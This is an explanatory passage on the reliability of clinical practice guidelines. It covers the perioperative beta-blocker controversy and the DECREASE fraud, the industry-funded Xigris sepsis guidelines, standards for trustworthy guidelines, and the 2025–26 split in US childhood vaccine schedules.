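American quality bodies adopted the practice anyway. According to *Quantity Over Quality*, a critique of performance measures in medicine, the National Quality Forum put beta-blockers on its list of 30 safe practices, and a national programme for surgical care made their use a measure of hospital quality. Poldermans later reported in DECREASE IV that bisoprolol also prevented cardiac deaths and heart attacks in patients at intermediate risk.

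The *3rd Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Evaluation of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology* describes three randomised trials by other researchers in 2005 and 2006 that found no protection in patients at low or intermediate risk and linked the drugs to slow heart rates and low blood pressure. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association still recommended beta-blockers for many surgical patients in their joint 2007 guidelines.

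### What POISE found

The trial that could settle the question was already under way. *Effects of extended-release metoprolol succinate in patients undergoing non-cardiac surgery (POISE trial)* (POISE Study Group, 2008) reports the final analysis of 8,351 patients at 190 hospitals in 23 countries. The patients were aged 45 or over, had or were at risk of hardened arteries, and were not already on a beta-blocker. Half were randomly assigned to take slow-release metoprolol, starting two to four hours before surgery and continuing for 30 days, and half to take a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which.

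| Outcome within 30 days | Metoprolol (4,174 patients) | Placebo (4,177 patients) | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Difference per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | 244 | 290 | 0.84 (0.70 to 0.99) | 11 fewer |
| Heart attack | 176 | 239 | 0.73 (0.60 to 0.89) | 15 fewer |
| Stroke | 41 | 19 | 2.17 (1.26 to 3.74) | 5 more |
| Death from any cause | 129 | 97 | 1.33 (1.03 to 1.74) | 8 more |

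(A hazard ratio reads like a risk ratio but also takes account of when events happen.)

POISE found that the drug improved the main outcome chosen in advance, which combined cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack and non-fatal cardiac arrest. This outcome did not include non-fatal strokes or deaths from infection. A panel that looked only at this outcome, or only at heart attacks, would have recommended a treatment that increased deaths. The non-fatal events also differed in severity. Fewer than half of the patients with non-fatal heart attacks had symptoms such as chest pain, while most stroke survivors needed help with everyday activities or were incapacitated.

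Some of the data in POISE were also fraudulent. Central checks raised doubts about 752 participants at six hospitals in Iran and 195 participants in Colombia, and auditors who visited the hospitals confirmed the fraud. The trial's leaders excluded all 947 participants before they knew the results.

### The guidelines after POISE

In 2009 the American societies narrowed their advice, recommending beta-blockers only for patients with coronary artery disease or at least two risk factors for it (Middleton, 2014). The European Society of Cardiology's guideline, published the same year, put the drugs in class I, the strongest category, for patients with coronary disease or an abnormal stress test who were having high-risk surgery.

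Poldermans was the lead investigator of the DECREASE trials and also chaired the panel that wrote the European guideline, so he led the group that judged his own trials. This is a conflict of interest even when no company is paying. The society later defended the guideline as the work of many experts rather than one person's opinion. But even a panel of many experts depends on the evidence available to it, and the DECREASE results offset those of POISE. When pooled, the trials suggested that beta-blockers had no effect on deaths, so the panel could give more weight to the heart attacks they prevented.

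The first DECREASE trial had also drawn a warning. *Perioperative β blockers in patients having non-cardiac surgery* (2008), a meta-analysis that questioned the American advice, rated it at high risk of bias.

Erasmus Medical Center dismissed Poldermans in November 2011. CardioExchange's *Prominent Dutch Cardiovascular Researcher Fired for Scientific Misconduct* (2011) quotes the hospital's findings that he had used patients' data without written permission, used fictitious data, and submitted two conference reports containing data he knew to be unreliable. The committee that issued a second report in October 2012 could not vouch for the findings of DECREASE IV, V or VI, according to Retraction Watch's *Final report on cardiology researcher Poldermans confirms claims of misconduct* (2012). In DECREASE IV, the researchers had enrolled patients who did not meet the published criteria, and hospital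 records did not confirm many of the heart attacks they had reported.

Poldermans accepted responsibility for missing consent forms but denied fraud. In *Erasmus Medical Center Releases Final Report on Cardiovascular Research Scandal* (2012), he told CardioExchange that water had damaged some records and the hospital had thrown others away. The committee never examined DECREASE I, the 1999 trial, because its remit went back only ten years, so no investigation has found misconduct in that trial or cleared it.

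A team at Imperial College London, including the cardiologists Graham Cole and Darrel Francis, then reanalysed the evidence without DECREASE. Their meta-analysis, published online in 2013 and in print in 2014, pooled nine other randomised trials with 10,529 patients. In these trials, 162 patients who started a beta-blocker died, compared with 129 on placebo, a risk ratio of 1.27 (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.60). The two DECREASE trials that had tested beta-blockers against no beta-blocker gave a risk ratio in the opposite direction, 0.42 (0.15 to 1.23).

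The meta-analysis mostly reflected POISE, which supplied 226 of the 291 deaths. The other eight trials together had 33 deaths on beta-blockers and 32 on placebo, so the meta-analysis is weaker independent evidence of harm than "nine trials" suggests. But the case for the guideline was even weaker, because the sound trials gave no sign that beta-blockers saved lives. A review prepared for the American societies, *Perioperative beta blockade in noncardiac surgery* (2014), also found more deaths and strokes when patients started the drugs within a day of surgery. With DECREASE excluded, it found too little evidence to judge an earlier start.

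In August 2013 the American and European societies jointly advised doctors to decide case by case whether to start beta-blockers, rather than starting them routinely. The European guideline kept its class I recommendation until 31 July 2014, six years after POISE and more than two and a half years after the dismissal (Cole and Francis, 2014, *Perioperative β blockade*). The BMJ reported that the European society then downgraded the recommendation and dropped the discredited papers. Cole and Francis objected that the advice still relied on DECREASE I, which came from the same team.

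Some of that delay is hard to excuse. A full revision takes time because the panel has to review every topic in the guideline, but the society could have suspended one recommendation much sooner. It had an interim position by 2013 and could have put that position at the top of the old guideline in 2011.

### How many people died?

The Imperial team also estimated how many deaths beta-blockers might be causing in the UK. Surgeons there carry out almost 2.5 million intermediate- or high-risk operations a year, and 47,286 patients die within 30 days. If beta-blockers raise the risk of death by 27%, withholding them lowers it by 21%, which would prevent about 10,000 of those deaths. The BMJ publicised the figure under the headline *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths*.

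The calculation assumes that all these patients started a beta-blocker because of the guideline, but many either were already taking one for another reason or had doctors who ignored the advice. Even under the team's assumption, the confidence interval runs from about 500 to nearly 18,000 deaths a year. Francis told NEJM's cardiology site that nobody could reliably assess the true extent of the damage.

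In January 2014 Cole and Francis published a far larger estimate in the *European Heart Journal*, of about 800,000 deaths across Europe over five years. Retraction Watch's *Quickest withdrawal ever?* (2014) reported that the journal soon removed the article from its website. The editor said the article had not had proper peer review. In February the journal published an editorial rebutting the article, which was still unavailable to readers, and a revised version came out eight months after the original, according to BioSpace's *A "Disappeared" Article, Finally Published, Raises More Disturbing Questions Of Scientific Misconduct*.

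The editorial did raise a substantial objection, which Medical Xpress' *Beta blockers and perioperative care* (2014) summarises. POISE gave a high dose just before surgery, whereas the European guideline recommended a low dose starting days earlier. The Imperial team replied that 100 mg of slow-release metoprolol equals about 75 mg a day of the ordinary form, a common dose. But that counts only the first tablet, and a POISE patient could take another 100 mg within six hours of surgery and 200 mg twelve hours after that. The Hospitalist's *Don't race to conclusions* notes that most clinicians would find this regimen unusually heavy.

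The evidence that a low, early dose was safe came mainly from DECREASE. Without DECREASE, nobody knew whether the recommended regimen helped or harmed. That uncertainty was enough reason to withdraw a class I recommendation, but it is not a basis for estimating how many deaths, if any, the recommendation caused.

Observational studies have not resolved this. *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival* found fewer deaths after hip fracture surgery among patients who took beta-blockers. Its comparison of users with non-users could mislead in the same way that such comparisons misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy. The study also can't show what happens when a patient starts the drug for the operation.

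### How much cardiology advice rests on trials

Beta-blockers at least had randomised trials behind them, which most recommendations in cardiology do not. American and European cardiologists label each recommendation with a class and a level of evidence. Class I means that doctors should do something, class II that the evidence or opinion is divided, and class III that they should not do it. The levels are cruder than GRADE's ratings:

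- Level A means several randomised trials or a meta-analysis. More recent definitions also allow a single large trial.
- Level B means one randomised trial or non-randomised studies.
- Level C means expert opinion, case studies or accepted practice.

Tricoci, Allen and colleagues counted these labels in the American guidelines in force in September 2008 (*Scientific Evidence Underlying the ACC/AHA Clinical Practice Guidelines*, 2009). In the typical guideline, 11% of recommendations were at level A and 48% at level C. The 2007 guideline that recommended beta-blockers before surgery had 6 of its 50 recommendations at level A, which was about average. The guideline on heart valve disease had only one out of 320 at that level.

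Ten years later, Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis and extended it to European guidelines in *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association … Guidelines*. The percentages below are shares of all recommendations, so they differ slightly from the medians.

| Guidelines in force | Recommendations | Level A | Level C | Level A within class I |
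|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, 2008 | 2,711 | 12% | 46% | 19% |
| American, 2019 | 2,930 | 8.5% | 41.5% | 14% |
| European, 2019 | 3,399 | 14% | 55% | 22% |

Fanaroff and colleagues compared 16 American and 16 European guidelines with their previous editions. The median share of recommendations at level A fell from 11.7% to 9.0% in the American guidelines and from 17.6% to 15.1% in the European ones. Researchers were still running trials, but each trial may answer one question and raise several more, and panels kept writing recommendations on points that no trial had addressed. In the American guidelines that had been revised, the number of recommendations rose by 48% between the first editions and the 2008 editions.

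Cardiology is one of the better-studied parts of medicine. Tricoci and colleagues suspected that guidelines in specialties with fewer large trials would have weaker evidence behind them. Fanaroff and colleagues cite later reviews in other medical and surgical fields that also found very few recommendations backed by several good trials.

However, the labels are only a rough measure of the evidence. On the 17 topics that both sets of guidelines covered, European panels gave level A to 13.3% of their recommendations and American panels to 7.5%, although both drew on similar studies. A more serious problem is that the level depends mainly on what kind of study exists. Two unsound randomised trials could earn the same letter as two sound ones, so a doctor who checked the level of evidence would have learned nothing about the problems with DECREASE.

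### When expert opinion is enough

Figures on reversals suggest that cardiology advice is more reliable than these counts might imply. Fanaroff and colleagues cite a review that followed class I recommendations from one edition of the American guidelines to the next. Panels later downgraded or reversed more than 25% of those based only on expert opinion, 19% of those based on one trial or observational studies, and fewer than 10% of those with better evidence.

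Recommendations based on expert opinion were therefore at least two and a half times as likely not to last as those based on good trial evidence, but nearly three-quarters of the opinion-based ones did last. That is weak evidence that they were right, since panels rarely reverse advice that nobody has tested. Some advice, such as asking about chest pain before an operation or restarting a heart that has stopped, doesn't need testing, because a trial that withheld either would be pointless or cruel.

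Experience is a poor guide to a drug's effect on deaths when that effect is small compared with the number of patients who would die anyway. In POISE, metoprolol caused about 8 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, on top of the 23 expected without it. A surgeon who operated on 200 such patients a year would see five deaths without the drug and six or seven with it, and could practise for decades without noticing the difference. But the surgeon would see slower heart rates every day and take them as a sign that the drug was working. Doctors misjudged the heart-rhythm drugs encainide and flecainide in much the same way.

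Tricoci and colleagues describe two ways to handle questions that trials haven't addressed. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care, avoids recommendations that evidence does not support. Cardiology panels try to cover every decision a doctor is likely to face. Their reasoning is that patients need treatment whether or not a trial exists, and that doctors may want guidance most when the evidence is thin.

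The cardiologists have a sound reason for giving advice, but it doesn't justify how confidently they often give it. In 2008, 481 of the 1,305 class I recommendations in American guidelines were based on level C evidence. Under GRADE, most such recommendations would have been conditional.

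## Sepsis guidelines, drug company money and standards for trustworthy guidelines

In 2004 an international panel published guidelines on sepsis, a condition in which an infection sets off organ failure. It recommended a new drug made by Eli Lilly, which had paid for most of the panel's work. Lilly withdrew the drug in 2011 after a second large trial found no benefit. Critics suspected that Lilly had used the guidelines to sell the drug, whereas in the beta-blocker case an investigator had chaired the panel that judged his own trials.

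### One trial and a divided panel

The drug, sold as Xigris, was drotrecogin alfa (activated), a manufactured copy of a human protein that limits clotting. The case for it rested on one trial, PROWESS, published in 2001. Among 1,690 patients with severe sepsis, 24.7% of those on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 30.8% on placebo. That is 61 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, a large effect for an illness that intensive care doctors had struggled to treat for decades.

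The investigators stopped the trial early because the drug seemed to be working. They had also changed the protocol and the cells used to make the drug while still recruiting patients, according to *Drotrecogin alfa (activated)*, a study of the drug's use in Britain. Serious bleeding affected 3.5% of treated patients and 2.0% of the others. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration split ten to ten on whether to approve the drug, sold as Xigris. The agency approved it in 2001, but only for patients at high risk of death, and asked for further trials in children and less severely ill adults.

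### The Surviving Sepsis Campaign

Xigris cost $6,800 per treatment and sold poorly. In 2002 Lilly hired a public relations firm, Belsito and Company. An article later made the firm's work widely known, and *The Latest Stealth Marketing Story* (2006) quotes from it at length. The plan had three parts. The first was to market the drug to doctors and the medical press. The second was to spread the word that hospitals were rationing it, and Lilly gave $1.8 million to a task force on the ethics of rationing in intensive care. The third was the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which aimed to raise awareness of sepsis and build support for treatment guidelines.

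The campaign's panel met in June 2003 and published its guidelines in March 2004. It recommended Xigris for patients at high risk of death and graded that recommendation B on a scale from A to E, while its recommendation to give antibiotics within an hour got an E.

The campaign then turned selected recommendations into "bundles", short sets of treatments that hospitals could use to measure their performance. One bundle included Xigris. The campaign promoted the bundles to hospital organisations and state governments, and Lilly paid for workshops.

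Guidelines like these can change what doctors do even when the doctors disagree with them. *Guidance in sepsis management* (Reade, Warrillow and colleagues, 2008) cites a survey of Chinese intensive care doctors about using pressure in a central vein to decide how much fluid to give. Only 47% believed in the method, but 86% used it because the campaign recommended it.

In October 2006 Peter Eichacker, Charles Natanson and Robert Danner, three doctors at the US National Institutes of Health, attacked the campaign in *Surviving sepsis*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They wanted drug and device companies banned from funding or influencing practice standards, directly or indirectly.

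### What the critics could show

Much of their case is documented. The Associated Press reported that Lilly provided more than 90% of the $861,000 in grants for the campaign and guidelines, and that about a fifth of the 46 guideline writers acknowledged earlier payments from the company. The campaign had disclosed Lilly's share of the funding in the guidelines. The Infectious Diseases Society of America declined to endorse the guidelines. Naomi O'Grady, who headed the panel that refused, said the main reason was that Lilly had "convened the whole panel".

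A later trial called ADDRESS tested Xigris in 2,613 patients at lower risk of death. Its monitors stopped it because it was unlikely to show a benefit. Of the patients on the drug, 18.5% died, compared with 17% of those on placebo, and serious bleeding was more common in the drug group. A supplement published eight months after the guidelines did not mention the trial, and neither did the manual that told hospitals how to use the bundles.

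People involved in the campaign disagreed about who had started it. Phil Dellinger, who helped lead the panel, said Lilly approached academics, who insisted that the company keep its distance. His co-chairman Jean Carlet said Lilly had pushed for the guidelines. John Marshall, a surgeon on the panel, credited the idea to the International Sepsis Forum, which Lilly also sponsored.

Any claim that the money changed the recommendation rests on inference. Eichacker and Natanson (2008), in *Medical Guidelines and Performance Measures*, wrote that the process "appears to have been overtaken for commercial purposes". Their evidence is the pattern of payments, timing and omissions, and they do not point to a sentence that Lilly altered. Eli Lilly's *In Response To A Letter To The Editor* (2006) denied any role in the content "beyond funding the initiative". The campaign's rules barred company staff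 from the meetings, and from seeing the recommendations before a journal had accepted the paper. The panel also kept members off subgroups where they had a potential conflict of interest. Carlet didn't think Lilly had influenced the guidelines, but added, "I might be wrong."

The B grade for Xigris is weak evidence of company influence. *Is the Current Management of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Really Evidence Based?*, a 2006 article by the campaign's Jean-Louis Vincent, explains that a B required a large randomised trial with clear results, while an E covered weaker kinds of evidence such as case series. Nobody will run a trial that withholds antibiotics from patients with sepsis, so early antibiotics could never earn a B. A panel with no company money could have graded both treatments as this one did. But the scale took no account of the doubts about PROWESS, and a hurried doctor could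 easily conclude that the case for Xigris was stronger than the case for antibiotics.

Leaving out ADDRESS is harder to defend, because doctors needed to know about a failed trial of a drug they were being urged to use. Lilly's money also paid for the bundles and workshops that brought the recommendation into hospitals. A company can gain a great deal from funding that work, even if it doesn't change the guideline's wording.

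Defenders of the campaign replied that nobody else would pay for it. Charles Durbin, quoted in *Perspectives on industry and sepsis* (2007), argued that public funders had not provided the resources the work needed, and called on them to do so. The blogger who quoted him complained that the critics should discuss the evidence on its merits, but they had already done so at some length, citing the failed trials and the bleeding.

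### The second trial

The panel revised its guidelines for 2008 without industry money and switched to GRADE. It now made only a weak recommendation for Xigris in adults at high risk of death, and strong recommendations against it in low-risk adults and in children. The change followed new trials, new funding rules and a new grading system, so we can't tell from it what effect removing Lilly's money had. The panel discussed making members with competing interests step aside, but couldn't agree on a threshold, so it settled for disclosure.

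European regulators had approved the drug in 2002 on condition that they review it every year. In 2007 they concluded that later studies had not reproduced the PROWESS result and asked Lilly for another placebo-controlled trial, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Xigris (drotrecogin alfa (activated)) to be withdrawn due to lack of efficacy*.

*Drotrecogin Alfa (Activated) in Adults with Septic Shock* (Ranieri, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reported the results of that trial, PROWESS-SHOCK, which enrolled 1,697 patients whose blood pressure remained dangerously low despite fluids.

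| Outcome | Xigris | Placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 28 days | 26.4% | 24.2% | 1.09 (0.92 to 1.28) |
| Death within 90 days | 34.1% | 32.7% | 1.04 (0.90 to 1.19) |
| Serious bleeding during treatment | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.25 (0.49 to 3.15) |
| Other bleeding during treatment | 8.6% | 4.8% | 1.80 (1.23 to 2.61) |

The confidence interval for deaths at 28 days is compatible with a reduction of at most 8%, well below the 19% in PROWESS. The patients at highest risk, for whom regulators had approved the drug, did no better than the rest. The trial showed that doctors had no good reason to use Xigris, but not that the drug killed people. Lilly announced a worldwide withdrawal on 25 October 2011, and the FDA (2011) told doctors the same day. Ten years earlier, half of the agency's advisers had wanted a confirmatory trial.

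### How common are financial ties?

The sepsis panel was not unusual. In *Prevalence of financial conflicts of interest among panel members*, Neuman, Korenstein and colleagues (2011) examined 14 North American guidelines on diabetes and high cholesterol and found that 150 of the 288 panel members (52%) had financial conflicts. Some panel members were given no opportunity to declare conflicts. Of the 73 who declared that they had none, 8 (11%) had one.

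In December 2006, *Correction* (Vincent, 2006) replaced an incomplete statement of interests in the article that set out the campaign's grades. The full statement lists grants or fees from 14 companies, including Lilly.

The link between financial ties and favourable advice is less certain than critics of industry often suggest. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) pooled the available studies in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*. Guidelines with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favour the drug or device, but the confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69 and the estimate came from only four studies of 86 guidelines. If half of the guidelines without conflicts recommended a drug, that ratio would mean 63% of those with conflicts did. Adding advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews gave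 the same ratio, with a narrower interval of 1.09 to 1.44.

These comparisons are observational, and a company may hire doctors who already like its drug, which would produce the same association without changing anyone's mind. This would still bias a guideline panel, because paying those doctors to travel, speak and publish makes them more likely to be invited onto it.

### Intellectual conflicts and the missing experts

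People can have a stake in a guideline without being paid. Vincent was an author of both PROWESS and the 2004 guidelines, so he had an academic interest in the drug apart from any payment. The critics had stakes too. Eichacker had voted against approving Xigris as an adviser to the FDA, and one of Reade's co-authors, Rinaldo Bellomo, declared that he was leading a government-funded trial of a treatment that their letter questioned.

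Panels find intellectual conflicts harder to manage because almost anyone who knows a subject well has published an opinion on it. Some panels at least ask members to declare these conflicts. Panel members for *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* 2016 declared academic as well as financial interests before taking part, and two medical societies paid for the work.

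Many doctors object that excluding everyone with company ties would remove the people who understand the evidence best. The second Xigris trial, PROWESS-SHOCK, lends this some support. Lilly funded the trial, and its results led to the drug's withdrawal. Marshall, Marco Ranieri and Jean-François Dhainaut helped run it after helping to write the 2008 guidelines. A ban on anyone with company ties would have excluded some of the researchers who knew most about the drug's weaknesses.

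But a panel can hear from experts without giving them a vote. Eichacker and Natanson proposed that doctors with ties to a company that stood to gain should neither chair a panel nor vote on it. Members without conflicts also seem easier to find than the objection implies, although it is harder for a rare disease with only a dozen specialists. In the survey by Neuman and colleagues, 16% of members on government-sponsored panels had conflicts, compared with 69% on other panels.

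### The 2011 standards

In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, issued eight standards for trustworthy guidelines, divided into 20 more specific ones. The last column below comes from *Needs assessment for updating IOM standards for trustworthy clinical practice guidelines* (2025), which asked 25 professional guideline developers whether each specific standard still holds. The figures are averages for the specific standards under each heading.

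| Standard | Main requirements | Still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish how the panel worked and who paid | 96% |
| Conflicts of interest | Declare interests before appointment and sell relevant investments; conflicted members in the minority; no conflicted chair; no role for funders | 69% |
| Panel membership | Include several disciplines, patients and the public | 52% |
| Link to systematic reviews | Use reviews that meet a companion set of standards | 66% |
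| Basis for recommendations | Explain the reasoning, benefits and harms, and rate the evidence and the strength of the advice | 84% |
| Wording | State exactly what to do and when, so that others can measure compliance | 86% |
| External review | Invite outside comment, keep reviewers' names confidential and record the responses | 81% |
| Updating | Date the guideline, monitor new evidence and revise when it matters | 73% |

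The Guidelines International Network, an association of organisations that write guidelines, published nine principles on conflicts of interest in 2015. They make many of the same points but are more specific about experts. A specialist with a conflict may join the discussion of a topic, but nobody with a direct financial conflict should decide the direction or strength of a recommendation. If a panel can't avoid having a conflicted chair, it should appoint an unconflicted co-chair to lead. The principles also cover indirect interests, such as an academic career built on one treatment, and call for a separate committee to enforce the rules.

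The 2004 sepsis panel might have met several of the American requirements on conflicts of interest. It disclosed its funders, a minority of its members acknowledged payments from Lilly, and the company had no formal role in the content. The standards do not prohibit company funding, although that ban was the reform critics most wanted. The rules on monitoring and updating would probably have done more good, because they would have required the panel to deal with the ADDRESS trial.

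### Scoring a guideline with AGREE II

AGREE II, the most widely used checklist for appraising guidelines, has 23 items in six groups: scope and purpose, involvement of the people affected, rigour of development, clarity, applicability, and editorial independence. At least two appraisers, and preferably four, score each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The score for each group is the number of points above the minimum as a share of the range available:

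score = (points given − minimum possible) / (maximum possible − minimum possible)

Appraisers score a guideline's editorial independence on two items, one on whether the funder influenced the content and the other on whether the panel recorded and dealt with competing interests.

| Appraiser | Funder's influence | Competing interests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 7 |

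The two appraisers gave 18 points in total. The minimum is 4 (two appraisers, two items, one point each) and the maximum is 28, so the domain score is (18 − 4)/(28 − 4), or 58%. Appraisers report the six domain scores separately, and AGREE II has no pass mark.

Published guidelines have often scored badly when checked for quality. In *The quality of clinical practice guidelines over the last two decades*, Alonso-Coello, Irfan and colleagues (2010) collected the scores that 626 guidelines received on the original version of AGREE. The average score was 60% for clarity, 43% for rigour and 30% for editorial independence. In *Failure of Clinical Practice Guidelines to Meet Institute of Medicine Standards*, Kung, Miller and Mackowiak (2012) checked 114 guidelines against 18 of the Institute's requirements and found that the typical guideline met eight. Most of these guidelines predate the 2011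 standards, so the results do not show whether the standards changed anything.

A high score shows that a panel followed a good process and described it well, but not that its advice is right. Appraisers read the guideline and its supporting documents but do not normally rerun the search or ask a hospital for patient records, so they would have had no way to detect the false data behind the beta-blocker guidelines. A panel can also gain points for editorial independence by stating that its funder had no influence, which appraisers can do little to check.

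A sound process also cannot make up for missing trials. In 2004 the sepsis guidelines had more recommendations at grade E, the lowest grade, than at all the other grades combined. *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice* notes that the latest edition still relies mostly on low-quality evidence, and that critics object to the panel basing strong recommendations on it.

### Revising the standards

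In a companion survey of 22 developers, only two said the 2011 guideline standards met all current and future needs. Half said most of the standards were fine but should be open to review, and eight wanted some changed immediately. Respondents complained about cost and rigidity, and asked for practical help with conflicts of interest, including intellectual ones.

Patient involvement had the least support of the 20 specific standards, with 10 of 25 respondents saying it still holds. One respondent doubted that patients need to appraise evidence and thought they could contribute more by helping to choose questions and outcomes, which is reasonable. But most respondents work for the organisations that have to comply, and the samples are tiny, so their answers are a better guide to which rules are burdensome than to which protect patients.

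The National Academies have begun to revise the companion standards for systematic reviews, but not the guideline standards, which contain the rules on panel members' conflicts of interest. The project page, *Finding What Works in Health Care*, lists the report as in progress, and the committee was still hearing evidence in late February 2026. The committee's brief includes the use of AI, patient involvement, and the balance between speed and rigour.

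Speakers at the February webinars described problems that the existing standards had not solved. *Evaluation of AHRQ Evidence-based Practice Center (EPC) Program Reports* (Holmer, 2026) draws on 5,024 comments by reviewers on 25 reviews produced for a US federal programme. Most comments did not concern methods. Among the internal reviewers' comments that did, 46% were about ratings of the strength of the evidence. External reviewers also complained of overstated conclusions and of protocols so rigid that the resulting reviews were of little use to doctors.

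In *Assessing Quality, Transparency, and Reporting of Individual Studies*, Moher (2026) wanted reviewers to check every included study against a database of retractions, and called for standards on using AI in reviews. He also proposed that the new standards require the data, code and materials behind the papers in a review, not just an offer to supply data on request.

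## Rival vaccine schedules in the United States

Until 2025 American doctors worked from one childhood vaccine schedule, which the government and the main medical societies agreed on. By the autumn of 2026 they had three: an older federal schedule that a court had restored, a shorter list that the president had ordered, and a schedule from the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the paediatricians' professional society.

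### One committee and the rules tied to it

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has made recommendations on vaccines since 1964, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) decides whether to adopt them. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) describes how the committee used to work. For each vaccine, a group of committee members and CDC staff met about once a month, gathered the evidence and presented it in public. From 2018 they used a fixed framework, Evidence to Recommendations, to weigh benefits, harms and other considerations. The full committee then voted, and the CDC's director usually accepted the result. From 1995 to 2024 the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) formally endorsed the resulting childhood schedule.

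The committee could recommend a vaccine for everyone of a given age, only for people at high risk, or under "shared clinical decision-making", where the doctor and parents decide case by case. That last category resembles a conditional recommendation under GRADE.

No statute requires the CDC to publish a schedule, but many laws depend on the committee's votes. Whoever controls the committee has some control over who pays for a vaccine and who can give it. Most private insurers must cover the vaccines the committee recommends without charging the patient. The federal Vaccines for Children programme, which supplies free vaccines to children who are poor or lack adequate insurance, buys from a list the committee draws up. Some states refer to the committee's advice in their rules on which vaccines pharmacists may give.

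### How the schedules split

In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of ACIP and appointed replacements. In August the administration removed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, after she refused to approve Kennedy's vaccine directives in advance, according to GIH (2026), an association of health funders. The AAP began publishing its own schedule that year. The new committee changed the advice on COVID-19 vaccines in September, and in December it changed the advice on the hepatitis B dose given to newborns. Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) lists both changes as moves from routine vaccination to shared decision-making.

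Federal officials bypassed even the new committee to make the larger change. In December President Trump told the health department to compare American practice with that of "peer, developed countries", and on 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director approved a schedule that federal officials had written. It moved rotavirus and flu vaccines to shared decision-making, limited the full recommendation for hepatitis A and one meningitis vaccine to children at high risk, and cut the HPV vaccine to a single dose. It did not remove any vaccine altogether. The AAP published a rival 2026 schedule, which 12 other medical and health groups endorsed.

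The AAP and other societies had sued, and on 16 March Judge Brian Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 committee members and the new committee's votes. He ruled on how the government had acted, not on whether its advice was medically right. He found that the CDC could not rewrite the schedule without the committee, because Congress had tied insurance coverage to the committee's recommendations (Medical Economics, 2026). He called the decision to bypass the committee "an abandonment of the technical knowledge and expertise embodied by that committee", according to YubaNet, a Californian news site. He also found that the new committee was probably not "fairly balanced", as federal law requires. The court counted only about six of the committee's 15 members as having meaningful expertise in vaccines, according to *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability,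 and health*, published by Your Local Epidemiologist, a newsletter that welcomed the ruling.

The government has appealed only the block on appointments. It accepted in *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) that the schedule from before 5 January continues whatever the appeal court decides. But the president has also issued two executive orders. The first, on 29 May, called the January proposals a "guiding resource" for federal agencies. The second, on 10 August, listed 11 diseases that all children should be vaccinated against. The White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) also calls for doctors to give vaccines at separate visits and advises states to reconsider their school requirements. The health department had 90 days, until 8 November, to present its plans for carrying out the order.

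On 2 September several medical societies issued flu and COVID-19 recommendations for the 2026–27 season because the CDC had not published its own. *Leading medical groups release flu, COVID vaccine recommendations as CDC guidance lags* (Landi, 2026) quotes Bruce Gellin's explanation: "We cannot allow the breakdown of the federal process to create a vacuum".

The appeal court heard the case on 6 October. The government's lawyer argued that the ruling had left the committee unable to meet, since a judge might block any new members too. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, reports that the court's chief judge, David Barron, was also unsure what harm the block on appointments was meant to prevent. By then the committee had cancelled two meetings, and it was likely to cancel a third, due later that month. But CIDRAP's *Still no ACIP quorum,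 collapsing lawsuits, and vaccine questions answered* argues that Kennedy could have filled the seats with qualified people through the normal vetting process without waiting for the appeal. (CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, also runs a project that reviews vaccine evidence independently of the government.)

### The reasons each side gives

The health department gave three main reasons for its January schedule. The first was that the United States recommends more childhood vaccines than comparable countries do. Its officials compared 20 countries and kept the full recommendation mainly for vaccines on which all of them agree. They also argued that trust in health care had fallen, and that giving parents more choice would restore it and protect vaccination rates in the long run. The third reason was safety. They wrote that manufacturers have "inadequate incentives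 to study vaccine adverse effects" and called for more placebo-controlled trials and studies of the schedule as a whole. In *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), the White House also argues for parental choice and religious freedom.

The AAP's president, Andrew Racine, replied in August that there was "no new evidence to justify significant changes" (ContagionLive, 2026). The AAP says it bases its advice on the health of children living in the United States. It said it stopped endorsing the federal schedule because Kennedy had filled the committee with people who had a history of spreading misinformation about vaccines. Some experts also object in principle to shared decision-making for vaccines that clearly prevent serious illness, and would keep it for cases where neither option is clearly better.

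The department has a point about gaps in research. In 2013 the Institute of Medicine, which wrote the standards for guidelines, also asked for more studies of the whole schedule. But it rejected a trial that would leave some children unvaccinated, because that would "needlessly endanger" them. Every vaccine on the schedule has been tested in clinical trials, though many newer ones were compared with an older vaccine rather than a placebo.

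The argument about trust is weaker. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service found that the department cited no study showing that weaker recommendations lead more people to vaccinate. The old committee had looked at this kind of evidence in April 2025, when it considered narrowing its advice on COVID-19 vaccines for children.

### Rotavirus

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea and dehydration in small children. The table shows what several bodies recommend and what they based it on.

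| Body | Advice | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| US health department, January 2026 | Parents and doctor decide | Some peer countries do not recommend it |
| CDC schedule restored by the court | All infants | Illness, hospital stays and deaths in American children |
| AAP, 2026 | All infants | The health of American children |
| Denmark | Not in the national programme | Deaths and lasting harm |
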